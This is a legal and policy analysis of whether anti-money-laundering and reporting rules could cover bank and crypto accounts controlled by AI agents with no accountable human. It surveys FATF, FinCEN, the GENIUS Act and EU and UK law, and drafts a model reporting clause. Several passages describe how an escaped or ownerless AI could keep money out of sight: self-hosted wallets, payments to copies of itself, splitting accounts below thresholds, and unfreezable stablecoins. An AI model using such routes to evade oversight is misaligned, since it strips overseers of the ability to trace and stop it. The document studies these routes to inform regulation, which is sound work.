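Honest owners would also have to give the government details of their payees and wallets even though no one suspected them. Some banks might close the accounts rather than do the paperwork, which would push users towards self-hosted wallets that FinCEN can monitor less easily. An exemption for owners who confirm each year that they supervise their AI would spare most honest owners the report, but it would also exempt the signatory in version B if he gave that confirmation without checking.

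## What does the extension of money-laundering rules to crypto firms show?

FATF's extension of its standards to crypto firms shows that governments can make more institutions report without changing what has to be reported. Since 2018, FATF has expected crypto exchanges and similar firms to report suspected crime and terrorist financing, as banks do. If governments extended the rules to AI companies in the same way, lawful earnings would still not be reportable. FATF's rules on the financing of weapons of mass destruction are a better model because they also apply to lawfully earned money, although they too left the duty to report suspicions unchanged. Another weakness of the crypto rules that matters for AI is that nobody has to report a payment from one self-hosted wallet to another.

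### Recommendation 15 and the travel rule

FATF's Recommendation 15 originally dealt with the risks of new technologies in general. In October 2018 FATF amended it to cover crypto assets, and in June 2019 it adopted an interpretive note requiring countries to license or register virtual asset service providers (VASPs), supervise them, and make them check customers and report suspicions. A country may instead ban such businesses.

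FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) quotes the definition of a VASP. A VASP is a "natural or legal person" that, as a business, does at least one of the following for somebody else: exchanging crypto for ordinary money, exchanging one crypto asset for another, transferring crypto, holding or controlling it, or providing financial services connected with an issuer's sale of it. Someone who only receives and spends her own coins is therefore not a VASP.

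The interpretive note also introduced the travel rule, which requires the names and other details of the sender and recipient to accompany a transfer. Suppose one of the maintenance AI's clients pays its $1,600 in stablecoins from one exchange to the AI's account at another. The client's exchange must collect both parties' details and send them to the AI's exchange. In version B, the details would name the signatory as the recipient, so the AI's exchange would receive the same misleading name it already had. FATF lets countries require less for transfers below $1,000, and the US applies its rule only from $3,000, so an American exchange could send this payment without the details.

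### From standard to enforcement

FATF (2026), the latest yearly update, gives ratings for 149 jurisdictions assessed against the crypto standard by April 2026. Only the Bahamas was fully compliant. Another 51 were largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant. About 35% had one of the top two ratings seven and a half years after the 2018 amendment. Some ratings are old, and the United States' rating of largely compliant dates from 2020.

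A survey in the same update shows better results, but governments reported on themselves and FATF did not verify their answers. Of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the question on the travel rule, 91 (83%) had passed laws to implement it, up from 85 (73%) in 2025. Much of the rise in the percentage occurred because fewer jurisdictions answered. The share that had assessed the risks of crypto rose from 76% to 86% for the same reason, as the number that had done so was 124 in both years.

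Enforcement lags further behind. Of the 91 jurisdictions with travel-rule laws, 55 (60%) had not yet issued findings or taken any other supervisory action under them, although FATF's summary calls this "almost half". The number of jurisdictions reporting such a law had risen to 91 from 35 three years earlier, in 2023, which was four years after the interpretive note. FATF's network has 205 members, though some of those without a travel-rule law ban crypto businesses altogether.

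Bans are hard to enforce too. In the survey, 33 jurisdictions prohibited crypto businesses wholly or partly, and FATF warns that a ban may fail unless authorities actively look for people breaking it. A country that banned AI-controlled accounts would likewise have to find them first.

The largest markets have done better. Most of the places in FATF's table of its members and other jurisdictions with important crypto sectors, which account for about 97% of the global market, report having the travel rule. But an AI needs only one exchange that asks few questions. According to the update, some offshore exchanges advise customers to get around local restrictions by disguising their location or giving false information.

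If FATF adopted a standard on AI-controlled accounts in early 2027 and countries moved at the same pace as they did on crypto, about a third of them would comply well by mid-2034. This is a rough guide. A rule for banks might spread faster because banks already have supervisors, whereas crypto required new licensing systems. But it might spread more slowly if it depended on detecting whether software controls an account.

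### New reporting institutions and new concerns

The extension to crypto firms gave exchanges that previously had no duty to report suspicions roughly the same duty as banks. If version A's owner moved her business from a bank to an exchange, the exchange would have to report suspected crime or terrorist financing, but it would have no more reason than the bank to report that an AI earned the money.

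The same would be true if a government required cloud companies to report suspicious activity. Unlike banks, they see how much computing a customer uses and perhaps what it is for. But under the present trigger for reporting, a company that sold an honest AI $28,000 of computing a month would have nothing suspicious to report.

Proliferation financing, the funding of the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, is a closer comparison. In 2012 FATF adopted Recommendation 7, which requires countries to freeze the assets of people and organisations that the UN Security Council has listed in connection with such weapons. In October 2020 FATF amended Recommendation 1 so that countries and firms must also assess and reduce the risk of anyone breaching or evading those sanctions.

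These rules apply even if the money is clean. A bank must freeze a listed company's income from honest trade just as it would freeze stolen money, because the concern is what the company might pay for. People who worry about an AI lawfully accumulating money have a similar concern.

The comparison has limits because Recommendation 20, which contains the duty to report suspicions, still covers only criminal proceeds and terrorist financing. Under the rules on proliferation, banks check customers against a list and tell the authorities what they have frozen, so staff don't have to judge whether a payment looks suspicious. Countries can go further, as Canada did in 2024 when it extended the duty to report suspicions to sanctions evasion.

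FATF could also rely on binding Security Council resolutions with named targets. No such resolution exists for AI, and a list of AI-controlled wallets would soon be out of date. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) notes that criminals frequently create new wallet addresses and abandon old ones, and software could do the same.

Terrorist financing is the better precedent for the reporting duty. After September 2001, FATF expanded what banks report to include lawful money meant for terrorism. But it also told countries to make terrorist financing a crime, so a bank that reports such money still suspects an offence. An AI that accumulates money lawfully commits no offence. An AI rule modelled on these precedents would therefore have to add a new concern, as FATF did for proliferation, and put it into the reporting duty, as FATF did for terrorism, but without a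 crime on which to base the suspicion. None of the three precedents shows how to do that.

### Payments with no firm in between

Suppose the maintenance AI keeps its stablecoins in a self-hosted wallet. When a client buys $1,600 of coins at an exchange and sends them to that wallet, the exchange can record the payment, and FATF's guidance expects it to ask the client for the recipient's details. The AI then sends $6,000 to the wallet of a copy of itself, and the copy pays a computing supplier that also has a self-hosted wallet. No reporting institution takes part in the last two payments.

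FATF calls this a "structural limitation" of the rules. The payments are visible on a public blockchain, but only as transfers between unnamed addresses. An exchange can monitor coins that its customers send to self-hosted wallets, but it sees less as the coins move through further wallets.

Nobody knows how large this gap is. In the survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated direct transfers between users called them high risk, but only 31 of 133 collected data on them. FATF tried to measure these transfers but could not give definitive figures because companies' data differed so much. There is even less evidence about AI agents. Mao and colleagues cite a claim that agents on one platform, Virtuals, had paid each other more than $3 million without escrow or any check on the work. The figure is unaudited and came from the promoters of a new payment standard.

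In 2013, five years before FATF acted, FinCEN issued guidance in the US that applied the rules for money transmitters to crypto exchanges but not to ordinary users. It did this by interpreting its existing rules, without a new statute, which shows how easily an agency can sometimes extend reporting duties to new kinds of institutions. Allen and colleagues see the exclusion of ordinary users as a sign that American regulation has gradually adapted to the preference in crypto for doing without intermediaries.

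FinCEN's 2019 guidance applied the same approach to wallets. A company that holds and controls customers' coins is a money transmitter, but a person who uses a self-hosted wallet to buy goods or services on her own behalf is not, because she owns the coins, has complete control over them and deals directly with the payment network. An AI that bought computing power this way would be doing what the guidance describes, although FinCEN was writing about people.

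In December 2020 FinCEN proposed a rule requiring banks and money transmitters to report crypto transactions above $10,000 between their customers and self-hosted wallets. It did not adopt the rule. The rule would have covered some payments into and out of the AI's wallet, but not a payment to another self-hosted wallet.

### Stablecoin issuers under the GENIUS Act

A stablecoin's issuer is the one company connected with every coin in circulation. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law on stablecoins, requires the government to treat approved issuers as financial institutions under the BSA. Gibson Dunn describes two 2026 proposals to implement this. One, from FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office, covers issuers' programs against money laundering and sanctions breaches. The other, from FinCEN and the federal bank regulators, would require issuers to identify their customers.

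Under the second proposal, an issuer would have to collect and verify information only about customers who deal with it directly. These are typically exchanges and large institutions, which buy coins from the issuer and resell them. The maintenance AI would receive its coins from clients and spend them with suppliers, so it would never be the issuer's customer. If it wanted dollars, it could sell the coins to somebody else instead of redeeming them with the issuer. FATF observes that most illicit activity in stablecoins takes place in this secondary market.

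The limit is understandable, because an issuer has no relationship with later holders and cannot demand identification from everyone who receives a coin. But it means the issuer could see $28,000 leave the AI's wallet every month without knowing whose wallet it was.

Many issuers can stop a coin from moving long after they have sold it, by blocking a wallet address or freezing the coins in it. Banks usually cannot do this. The GENIUS Act requires approved issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to do so, and FATF suggests that an issuer asked to freeze a suspect wallet might also monitor it and file a report. This partly fills the gap for crime, but it does little about an honest AI, because the authorities would have no offence on which to base a request to freeze its wallet.

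Freezing also encourages people to use coins that nobody can freeze. FATF reports that an issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the Cambodian group Huione. The group then launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised that it could not be frozen. If governments began to freeze AI agents' money, some agents or their deployers could move to such coins.

### Could the agent, its deployer or its wallet provider have to report?

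The agent almost certainly cannot be a VASP, because the definition requires a natural or legal person and FATF states that its standards do not apply to software. FinCEN's 2019 guidance is less clear. If a decentralised application accepts and transmits value, the guidance applies the definition of a money transmitter to the application, its owners or operators, or both. Applying it to the application is hard to reconcile with the BSA regulations, which define a person as an individual, an organisation or another entity with legal personality. It is also hard to see how FinCEN could fine a program that nobody owns.

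The maintenance AI would fall outside both definitions as long as it moved only its own money, but not if it exchanged coins for customers. In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Mustafa Goklu, who had swapped cash for bitcoin in person for a commission. According to Gibson Dunn, the court rejected his argument that this was not money transmitting. An AI agent that charged customers for this service would be in the same kind of business.

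Someone would then have to find a person responsible for the exchange agent. FATF has faced this problem with decentralised finance (DeFi), in which smart contracts provide services such as lending and trading. It treats people as VASPs if they have "control or sufficient influence" over an arrangement that provides VASP services. Signs of this include profiting from the arrangement or being able to change its settings. A deployer who could rewrite the exchange agent's instructions and collected its fees would probably meet the test.

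FATF divides DeFi arrangements into three groups, which roughly match the situations such an agent could be in. If a known person controls the arrangement, that person must comply with FATF's standards. If somebody controls it but the authorities cannot identify them, the standards formally apply, but countries may have to treat the arrangement as unregulated. If nobody controls it, the standards do not apply, and countries are supposed to reduce the risk in other ways, such as by requiring exchanges and banks to manage the risks of dealing with it.

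The test has had little effect so far. In FATF's 2026 survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any DeFi arrangement on their territory that qualified as a VASP. Four required such arrangements to be licensed or registered, and only two had licensed or registered one. Regulators would probably find the deployer of an AI agent just as hard to identify, particularly if the deployer had given up control.

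Whether the rules cover a wallet provider depends on what it does. A company that holds an agent's coins is a VASP and a money transmitter. One that only supplies software for a self-hosted wallet is usually neither, although FATF would count a provider as a VASP if it also exchanged or transferred coins for its users as a business. If an agent generated its own keys inside sealed hardware, the wallet's maker would have no access to the coins and little to report.

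Even if a deployer were a VASP, its duty would mainly be to report suspicious transactions by the agent's customers. That status wouldn't require anyone to report the agent's own lawful income. The authorities would gain a licence in a person's name and the right to inspect the business.

### FATF on AI agents

FATF's 2026 reports on crypto treat AI mainly as a tool for criminals. In its yearly update, FATF warns that AI agents could look for flaws in smart contracts and write code to exploit them, making attacks faster and more precise. It also describes recruitment scams in which thieves used invented profiles and deepfake video interviews to persuade victims to install malware or grant access to their wallets. The thieves stole more than $1 million. FATF also warns that criminals can avoid the safeguards of commercial AI services by running openly available models on their own hardware.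 According to the DeFi report, advanced AI could also make weaknesses in open-source financial software easier to find.

The update does not discuss an AI that earns or holds money for itself. It recommends that supervisors take account of firms' controls against deepfakes and synthetic identities. Better controls would make it harder for the AI in version C to open an exchange account under a false name, but they would not stop version B, because the signatory would pass the check with his own face and passport.

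## What change in the law would make AI control reportable?

Only a change in the statute would clearly require a US bank to report honest earnings solely because no human controls them. FinCEN could issue an alert much sooner, but an alert wouldn't require banks to file reports. A new regulation could require it, though a court would probably strike the regulation down if it covered lawful income. Legislators could also leave the reporting rule alone and require every AI with its own money to have a registered human. An unregistered AI would then involve a violation of the law, and banks already report such violations.

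As of December 2026, no known bill in Congress, the UK Parliament or the EU institutions would make AI control a ground for reporting an account. Some scholars have proposed registering AI agents, but mainly to settle who is liable for them.

### An alert from FinCEN

FinCEN can issue an alert without inviting public comment, because an alert explains existing duties rather than changing them. In September, FinCEN (2026) published one on crypto investment scams run from compounds in Southeast Asia, in which it gave banks a list of red flags and urged them to report. FinCEN also published an analysis of 33,904 reports about such scams, covering about $12.7 billion, that institutions filed between 8 September 2023 and the end of 2025.

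FinCEN (2023) issued an earlier alert on the first of those dates, asking institutions to write "FIN-2023-PIGBUTCHERING" in their reports on pig-butchering scams. A shared search term lets analysts find related reports among the millions that FinCEN receives each year. A term for AI control could give FinCEN its first count of accounts in which a bank had noticed software making the decisions.

The count would be rough. According to Sumsub (2026), a company that sells identity checks, FinCEN cautioned that the rise in scam reports may partly reflect wider use of the search terms, and that the totals can include duplicate transfers, attempted payments and errors. A rise in reports labelled "AI" might likewise mean only that more banks had learned the label.

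Scams are crimes, so banks already had a duty to report them before either alert. An alert on AI control would not be based on an existing duty to report. In a July alert on student-aid fraud, FinCEN (2026) restated the SAR rule and told banks to also consider the customer's history and the surrounding facts, because "no single red flag is determinative". The alert mentions AI as a tool for fraudsters, who may use chatbots to do the coursework of students they have enrolled under stolen identities.

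FinCEN could issue a similar alert that lists the use of software to run an absent person's account as a red flag for a borrowed identity. In version B of the maintenance business, the alert might prompt the bank to phone the signatory. If he explained the payments truthfully, the bank would still have nothing to report.

FinCEN's statutory role also suits this narrower kind of alert. The U.S. Code directs it to identify emerging trends in money laundering and "other financial crimes". Another provision requires it to publish typologies, defined as techniques for laundering money or financing terrorism, and selling software maintenance does not fit that definition.

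In July 2026, FinCEN's list of search terms had none for AI control. The closest was a 2024 term for fraud using deepfakes. FinCEN can also easily withdraw an alert. The list shows that it withdrew two on settler violence in the West Bank on 29 January 2025, nine days after a new president took office.

The Treasury could go slightly further by adding uncontrolled AI to its list of national priorities against illicit finance. It must update the list at least every four years, but in July 2026 FinCEN was still citing the 2021 version. A new priority would lead banks to examine AI-controlled accounts more closely without changing what they have to report.

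### A new limb in the SAR regulation

FinCEN could add a fourth category of reportable transactions to the SAR rule for banks, covering transactions in accounts that an AI controls. It would first have to publish a proposal and invite comments. Section 5318(g)(5) of the U.S. Code also requires the Treasury to consult the attorney general and the bank supervisors before it imposes a SAR requirement, and to consider the burden on the firms that file.

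The time rulemaking takes varies widely. FinCEN drafted the original SAR rule in 1995 and finished it in 1996, but it first asked for comments on reforming banks' compliance programs in September 2020, proposed a rule in July 2024 and proposed a new one in April 2026. Rules can also be delayed after they are final. FinCEN has postponed its SAR rule for investment advisers until January 2028.

The greater difficulty is legal, because FinCEN could delete the words about a possible violation of law from its own rule but not from the statute.

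FinCEN might argue that the BSA's purposes are wider than this. According to the U.S. Code's *Declaration of purpose*, one purpose is to require reports that are "highly useful" in criminal, tax or regulatory investigations and risk assessments. A report that nobody supervises a business earning $40,000 a month could help a tax inspector or a regulator. National security also appears in the declaration, but in connection with assessing the risks of money laundering, terrorist financing, tax evasion and fraud. The passage on intelligence work covers only protection against terrorism.

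Congress told the Treasury to consider these purposes when it uses its power over suspicious transactions. They do not remove the limits on that power or give FinCEN a separate power to require reports.

A second argument relies on the phrase "other forms of illicit finance" in section 5318(a)(2), the provision that divided the courts over the real estate rule. FinCEN's April proposal takes its definition of illicit finance from a 2017 sanctions statute, which includes other illicit financing "as defined by the President". A president could try to define money held by an uncontrolled AI as illicit. But "illicit" normally means unlawful or forbidden, and applying it to fees for work that clients ordered and received strains that meaning.

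FinCEN's arguments have been weaker since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended a 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although they may be persuaded by the agency's reasoning and must respect any discretion Congress gave it. FinCEN could argue that Congress let it decide which suspicious transactions banks should report, but that discretion does not obviously extend to transactions that are not relevant to any violation.

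A narrower limb would have a better chance. It could apply when software appears to decide the payments and the bank, after asking, cannot find anyone who can explain them. FinCEN could defend it by arguing that these circumstances are a sign that someone has borrowed an identity. But banks already have to report unusual payments that nobody can explain, so the new limb would add little.

### A duty to register

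Congress could make it an offence to let an AI system hold or spend more than a set amount unless somebody had registered the system and named a human who could stop it. The maintenance business in version B would then be unlawful if nobody had registered its AI system, even if all 25 clients were satisfied. A bank that suspected this would suspect a violation of law, so the current wording of the reporting statute would cover its report.

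FinCEN has already treated pay for ordinary work as reportable because of who did the work. In a November alert about people without legal status in the US who send money abroad, FinCEN (2025) told money services businesses that reportable transactions include cross-border transfers of funds "derived from unlawful employment". Those funds could be pay for picking fruit or cleaning offices. In June, FinCEN's *Joint Advisory on Non-Work Authorized Populations and Their Employers* (2026) gave financial institutions a search term and, by the U.S. Treasury's count, 18 red flags.

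The precedent has limits, because an alert is only FinCEN's view of the law, which a court need not accept. The transaction must also fit one of the SAR rule's three categories, so a violation of some law is not enough. The most obvious category is illegal funds, which covers money that comes from illegal activity. A business that only failed to file a form could argue that its income came from maintenance, not from the missing form. Congress could meet this argument by banning the operation of an unregistered AI business, rather than only requiring the form, so that the income came from the prohibited activity itself.

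A state legislature could pass a similar law, but a federal law would fit the SAR rule better because the rule's provision on illegal funds refers in part to plans to break federal law.

FinCEN could do some of this without Congress by amending its customer due diligence rule to make banks ask a company who can stop any software that controls its payments. If somebody then put forward a nominee and arranged payments to get around the question, the evasion limb might apply. FinCEN has spent the past two years reducing what it asks about companies' owners, so it is unlikely to make this change soon.

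Blycha, Myint and colleagues make the fullest proposal for a registry in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). They would register each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons, and digital legal instruments would check each of the system's acts against its authority as the act happens. They also discuss requiring registration to take part in the economy. They warn that unregistered agents that can copy themselves could contribute to broad economic instability if governments are slow to act.

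For this plan to help banks with financial reporting, the registry would have to name a human being. A legal person can be a company, so an AI could otherwise be tied to an LLC that no human runs.

Noam Kolt's proposal for an identifiable human comes closer, but it would be hard to apply in two situations that Brensing takes from Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind. An "escaped AI" acts beyond its owner's control, and an "orphan AI" has lost the person it acted for. Neither AI can be prosecuted for failing to register, and in version C there may be no human to prosecute instead.

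Legislators could partly solve this by requiring whoever gives up control of an AI to shut it down or hand it to someone else, and by barring banks and cloud companies from serving an unregistered one. A bank could then check for a registration number, which is much easier than judging from payments whether software is in charge.

A registry also takes time and lasting political support, as the short life of ownership reporting under the Corporate Transparency Act suggests.

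### An amendment of the Bank Secrecy Act

Most directly, Congress could add a second ground for reporting to section 5318(g)(1), requiring banks to report any account that an AI controls and for which no person is accountable. This would remove the doubt about FinCEN's power, but not the constitutional objections.

Under the existing provision, the Treasury "may" require reports. If Congress kept that word, FinCEN could leave the new power unused, as it has with its 2004 power over cross-border transfers. Congress would need to write "shall" and set a deadline, and even that might not produce a quick result. The last major reform of the BSA became law on 1 January 2021, and nearly six years later FinCEN had still not finished the changes to banks' programs that the reform called for.

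The safe harbor already covers any report made under section 5318(g), so it would cover a report that the new ground required. Congress would only have to add protection for voluntary reports, for instance where a bank thinks an AI controls an account that is too small to be reportable. Congress could make good faith a condition, as the Eleventh Circuit did in *Lopez*. That seems sensible, because a bank could otherwise pass on an innocent customer's records by claiming that an AI controlled the account.

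### The European and British equivalents

| Change | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on warning signs | AMLA could include AI control in the guidelines it must issue by July 2027 | The National Crime Agency could publish an alert and a code for firms to use in their reports |
| A new ground for reporting | The Commission would have to propose an amendment to the 2024 Regulation, and the Parliament and Council would have to agree | Parliament would have to amend the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 |
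| A registration duty | The EU or a member state could create one, but under the EU's minimum definition the breach would generally have to carry more than a year in prison | Parliament could create one, but the breach would have to be an offence that produces criminal property |

Adding a new ground for reporting would be slow in the EU. The Commission proposed the current package in 2021, the EU adopted it in 2024 and most of it will apply from July 2027. The registration route would work better there, because Article 69 already covers activities related to crime. A European bank would therefore not have to decide whether the maintenance fees were the proceeds of the failure to register.

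Whether a British bank would have to report an AI's income would depend on how the offence was drafted. In *R v McDowell and Singh* (2015), the Court of Appeal distinguished between two men who had traded without official permission. One had brokered arms deals without a licence. The law prohibited unlicensed brokering, so his commission was a benefit from crime. The other had dealt in scrap metal without registering. His offence was failing to register, so the income from his otherwise lawful trading was not a benefit from crime. The case concerned confiscation, but the same Act defines what banks must report. To make an AI's income reportable, a British law would therefore have to ban unregistered operation itself, as well as requiring registration.

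The UK could avoid the problem with a separate power to demand information, like the one it has for social security.

### Can a law define AI control?

Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent as any system that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal "without a human approving each action". This definition would be far too broad a ground for bank reports, because it could include an automated investment adviser, a program that moves a company's spare cash overnight and an assistant that buys groceries. Owners like the one in version A would all be reportable. The definition may suit a registry meant to cover everything from trading programs to drones.

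Critics can reasonably object that any definition will have this problem. A definition that refers to a particular technology, such as large language models, will soon be out of date. One that depends on how many decisions the software makes is easy to avoid, since a person can approve a hundred payments with one click. A bank also cannot see most of what such definitions depend on.

One reply is that reporting should depend more on whether an accountable person exists than on what the software does. A company's finance director is accountable for its payroll program, however sophisticated the program is, so this test excludes most ordinary automation. It also fits the concern that nobody can stop the spending, and a bank can check for an accountable person by phoning someone.

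The test has a weakness, which Brensing identifies in another context. Assigning responsibility for an autonomous system to its owner can become a formality with no connection to who makes the decisions. The signatory in version B would satisfy a law that required only a name. A law that depended on how closely he watched the account would have to set a standard of attention that many honest owners would fail.

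Accountability cannot be the only test either, because subscriptions and standing orders can keep running for months after an account holder dies or loses the capacity to manage money. Nobody oversees those payments, but they have nothing to do with AI. The law therefore needs both conditions, even though each will produce some errors.

### A model clause

Congress could use the following clause as the new ground in the BSA:

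1. A bank must report an account to FinCEN if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the account is AI-controlled and has no accountable person.
2. An account is AI-controlled if an AI system decides how most of its money is spent or kept, and no person approves the payments or fixes their terms in advance.
3. An accountable person is a human being who has agreed to answer for the account, can stop its payments and has reviewed them in the past 90 days.
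4. The duty applies if more than $10,000 leaves the account in a calendar month or the balance exceeds $100,000.
5. The clause does not apply to accounts of public bodies or listed companies, or to accounts that a regulated financial firm manages for a customer.
6. The safe harbor covers reports under this clause, and voluntary reports about smaller accounts if the bank makes them in good faith.

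The SAR rule applies when a bank "has reason to suspect" something. The clause uses a stricter standard, "reason to believe", because a bank might have reason to suspect software whenever an account is active at three in the morning, and many accounts are. Requiring actual knowledge would be too strict, because a bank could avoid the duty by never asking. The clause does not require a bank to search for AI, but it does not let the bank ignore good evidence.

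The balance matters because the current SAR rule covers only transactions. An AI that earned $12,000 a month and spent almost nothing would have a balance above $100,000 in the ninth month.

In version A, the AI controls the account, but the owner reviews the books and can shut the business down, so the bank has nothing to report. If the owner fell ill and did not look at the account for four months, the bank would have to report the business even though nothing else about it had changed. Letting her appoint a deputy would prevent many such reports.

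In version B, the $28,000 cloud bill exceeds the monthly amount. The signatory has not looked at the account for months, so he is not an accountable person, and the bank must report once it learns this. The clause matters most if he shows the bank genuine contracts and truthfully says that software does everything. Under the present rule, the bank would probably accept that explanation and not report.

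But the clause gives him a reason to lie, or to log in just to meet the 90-day test. If the bank phoned him in the morning, he could pass by reading through the payments that afternoon. Congress could count only reviews that took place before the bank's call, but somebody could still pay him a small fee to look at the account four or five times a year. He would then satisfy the wording of the clause without making any decisions.

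In version C, no real person has agreed to answer for the account, so the clause applies if the bank discovers that an AI controls it. The bank would already have to file a SAR about the false name, so the clause would mainly ensure that the report mentioned the AI. As with the threshold report, the AI could stay below the monthly amount by splitting its business among three banks. Each balance would rise by $4,000 a month, so none would have to report for about two years. The AI could avoid the clause altogether by using a self-hosted wallet.

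Some of the clause's unnecessary reports would be about people in difficulty. If a shopkeeper spent four months in hospital while an AI bookkeeper chose which suppliers to pay, the bank might have to report him. The exemption for managed accounts prevents reports about a larger group, savers who let an automated adviser manage their pensions and seldom look at them. But it also gives AI companies a reason to buy or partner with a regulated firm, so that the exemption covers the agents they sell.

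A registry would make the clause easier to apply, because the bank could look up the accountable person instead of judging how closely he watched the account. Someone would still have to check that he was doing more than lending his name, and the registrar could do that no better than the bank.

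## What limits do constitutions and data-protection law set?

The US Constitution would probably allow Congress to make banks report AI-controlled accounts even when nobody suspects a crime. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that customers have no constitutional right to keep a bank's records about them from the government. A 2026 ruling on phone data weakened the reasoning behind that decision but did not overturn it. European courts are stricter and would ask whether the reports were necessary for a serious public purpose. A duty to report every account that software runs would probably fail that test.

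### Bank records and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home, but banks send FinCEN millions of reports a year without a judge's approval. Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s allow this.

A bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union were among those who challenged the BSA in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the challenge 6–3. It allowed the government to make banks keep records because the banks were parties to the transactions and officials could see the records only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena. Reports go straight to the government, so the Court gave other reasons for allowing them. The Treasury's regulations covered only "abnormally large transactions in currency", above $10,000, and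 banks already had much of the information. The Court also accepted that Congress had a tenable reason to connect such transactions with wrongdoing.

The Court did not decide whether the reports violated the customers' own rights. None of the depositors had claimed to make cash transactions above $10,000, so none could show that the rule affected them.

Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority but wrote separately, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun. He warned that a "significant extension" of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions "can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs". He was also troubled that officials could read the reports without asking a judge. The government would have lost without these two votes, so its victory depended on the rules' limited scope.

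Powell also wrote the Court's opinion in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which addressed customers' rights directly. Federal agents had used subpoenas to get the bank records of a man they suspected of making untaxed whiskey. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not stop the government from obtaining information that someone has revealed to a third party, here the bank. This rule is called the third-party doctrine. *Shultz* had left open whether it mattered that the BSA compelled banks to keep the records, and the Court held in *Miller* that it did not.

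In a footnote, Powell noted that the agents had used narrow subpoenas and that the case did not involve a wide inquiry at officials' discretion. *Miller* therefore supports a subpoena for one customer's records more clearly than a standing duty to report thousands of customers.

Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act. *The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978*, a law-review article, criticises the Act for giving customers only procedural rights. The Act also exempts reports required by other federal laws, so it would not restrict a new federal duty to report AI control. Some states protect customers better. In an opinion on state privacy law, the California Attorney General cites *Burrows v. Superior Court* (1974), in which the state's highest court held that depositors can reasonably expect their bank to keep their records confidential. But a state constitution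 cannot override a federal reporting duty.

### Phone records and the third-party doctrine

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a phone company's records of where a customer's phone had been. *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, explains that the ruling covered as little as seven days of data. The Court reasoned that the data reveals a great deal about a person and that phones have become central to modern life. Chief Justice John Roberts added that the decision left *Miller* in place.

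Bank records resemble phone records in both respects. Payments can show which doctor a person sees and which causes she supports, and few adults can manage without an account. Justice William Douglas wrote in his *Shultz* dissent that "a person is defined by the checks he writes". Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting in *Carpenter*, thought that financial records reveal more than phone locations do, and used this to argue against protecting either.

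On 29 June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had made Google provide location data for phones near the bank. The data covered only a few hours, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The user had also chosen to turn on Google's location history, which looks much more like handing information to a third party. The Court still held, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

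Paying a bill is also ordinary, so her reasoning could extend to banks. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the dissenters predicted "seismic" effects on Fourth Amendment law. But *Chatrie* concerned phones. *Miller* concerned bank accounts, and lower courts must follow it in cases it directly governs until the Supreme Court overrules it. Before *Chatrie*, two federal appeals courts had also applied *Miller* to crypto exchanges. One of them, the First Circuit, ruled against a Coinbase customer in 2024 after the tax authorities had obtained records on more than 14,000 people.

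Even if a court decided that bank reports were searches, it might still find them reasonable. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, notes that *Chatrie* left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant in that case was valid.

An AI's control of an account also affects how much the payments reveal about a person. If software chooses a maintenance business's clients and suppliers, the payments show little about the private life of an absent signatory. If an AI assistant pays a woman's doctor and donates to her church, the records reveal far more about her. A reporting rule that covered personal AI assistants would therefore be more vulnerable to legal challenge than one limited to businesses.

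### Challenges to border orders and ownership reporting

The Fourth Amendment has helped block one recent extension of bank reporting. In May 2025 Judge Fred Biery stopped FinCEN from enforcing the $200 cash threshold in its southwest border geographic targeting order (GTO) against a group of Texas money services businesses. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) finds that the GTO probably violates the amendment.

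The government argued that *Shultz* had already settled the matter. Biery replied that *Shultz* had approved a uniform national rule for abnormally large transactions, while this order singled out certain businesses and covered everyday ones. He also relied on *United States v. Morton Salt Company* (1950), which lets agencies demand business records unless the demand is too sweeping or unrelated to a proper inquiry. Small firms were spending hours a day on the forms, and customers had to supply details such as their occupation and Social Security number. He read *Miller* together with *Carpenter* on the customers' privacy and declined to extend the older rulings.

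The evidence for the border order also troubled him. Earlier GTOs had followed investigations of businesses in the area the order covered. FinCEN issued one for the Los Angeles fashion district in 2014, for example, after raids in which officers seized more than $90 million in cash. But the cases FinCEN cited for the border order came from cities such as Sacramento and Atlanta.

A second Texas judge adopted Biery's reasoning in October 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. The appeals courts have not settled the question. The Ninth Circuit upheld the California injunction in July 2026 but declined to rule on the Fourth Amendment claim, according to a statement from the court quoted by Papers, Please! (2026), a civil-liberties website. The Fifth Circuit heard the government's appeal in Biery's case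 on 3 November 2025 (Tan 2025, *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi*). The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents businesses challenging the order, was still waiting for a decision in July 2026, and there was no sign of one by December.

These rulings would be less useful to an opponent of AI reporting than they first appear. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Blocks FinCEN's Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026) reports that the $200 threshold covered about 99% of monthly transactions at the San Diego business in the California case. The owner said the forms would take 14 to 17 extra hours a day. One annual report on an account that spends more than $10,000 a month would be a much smaller burden.

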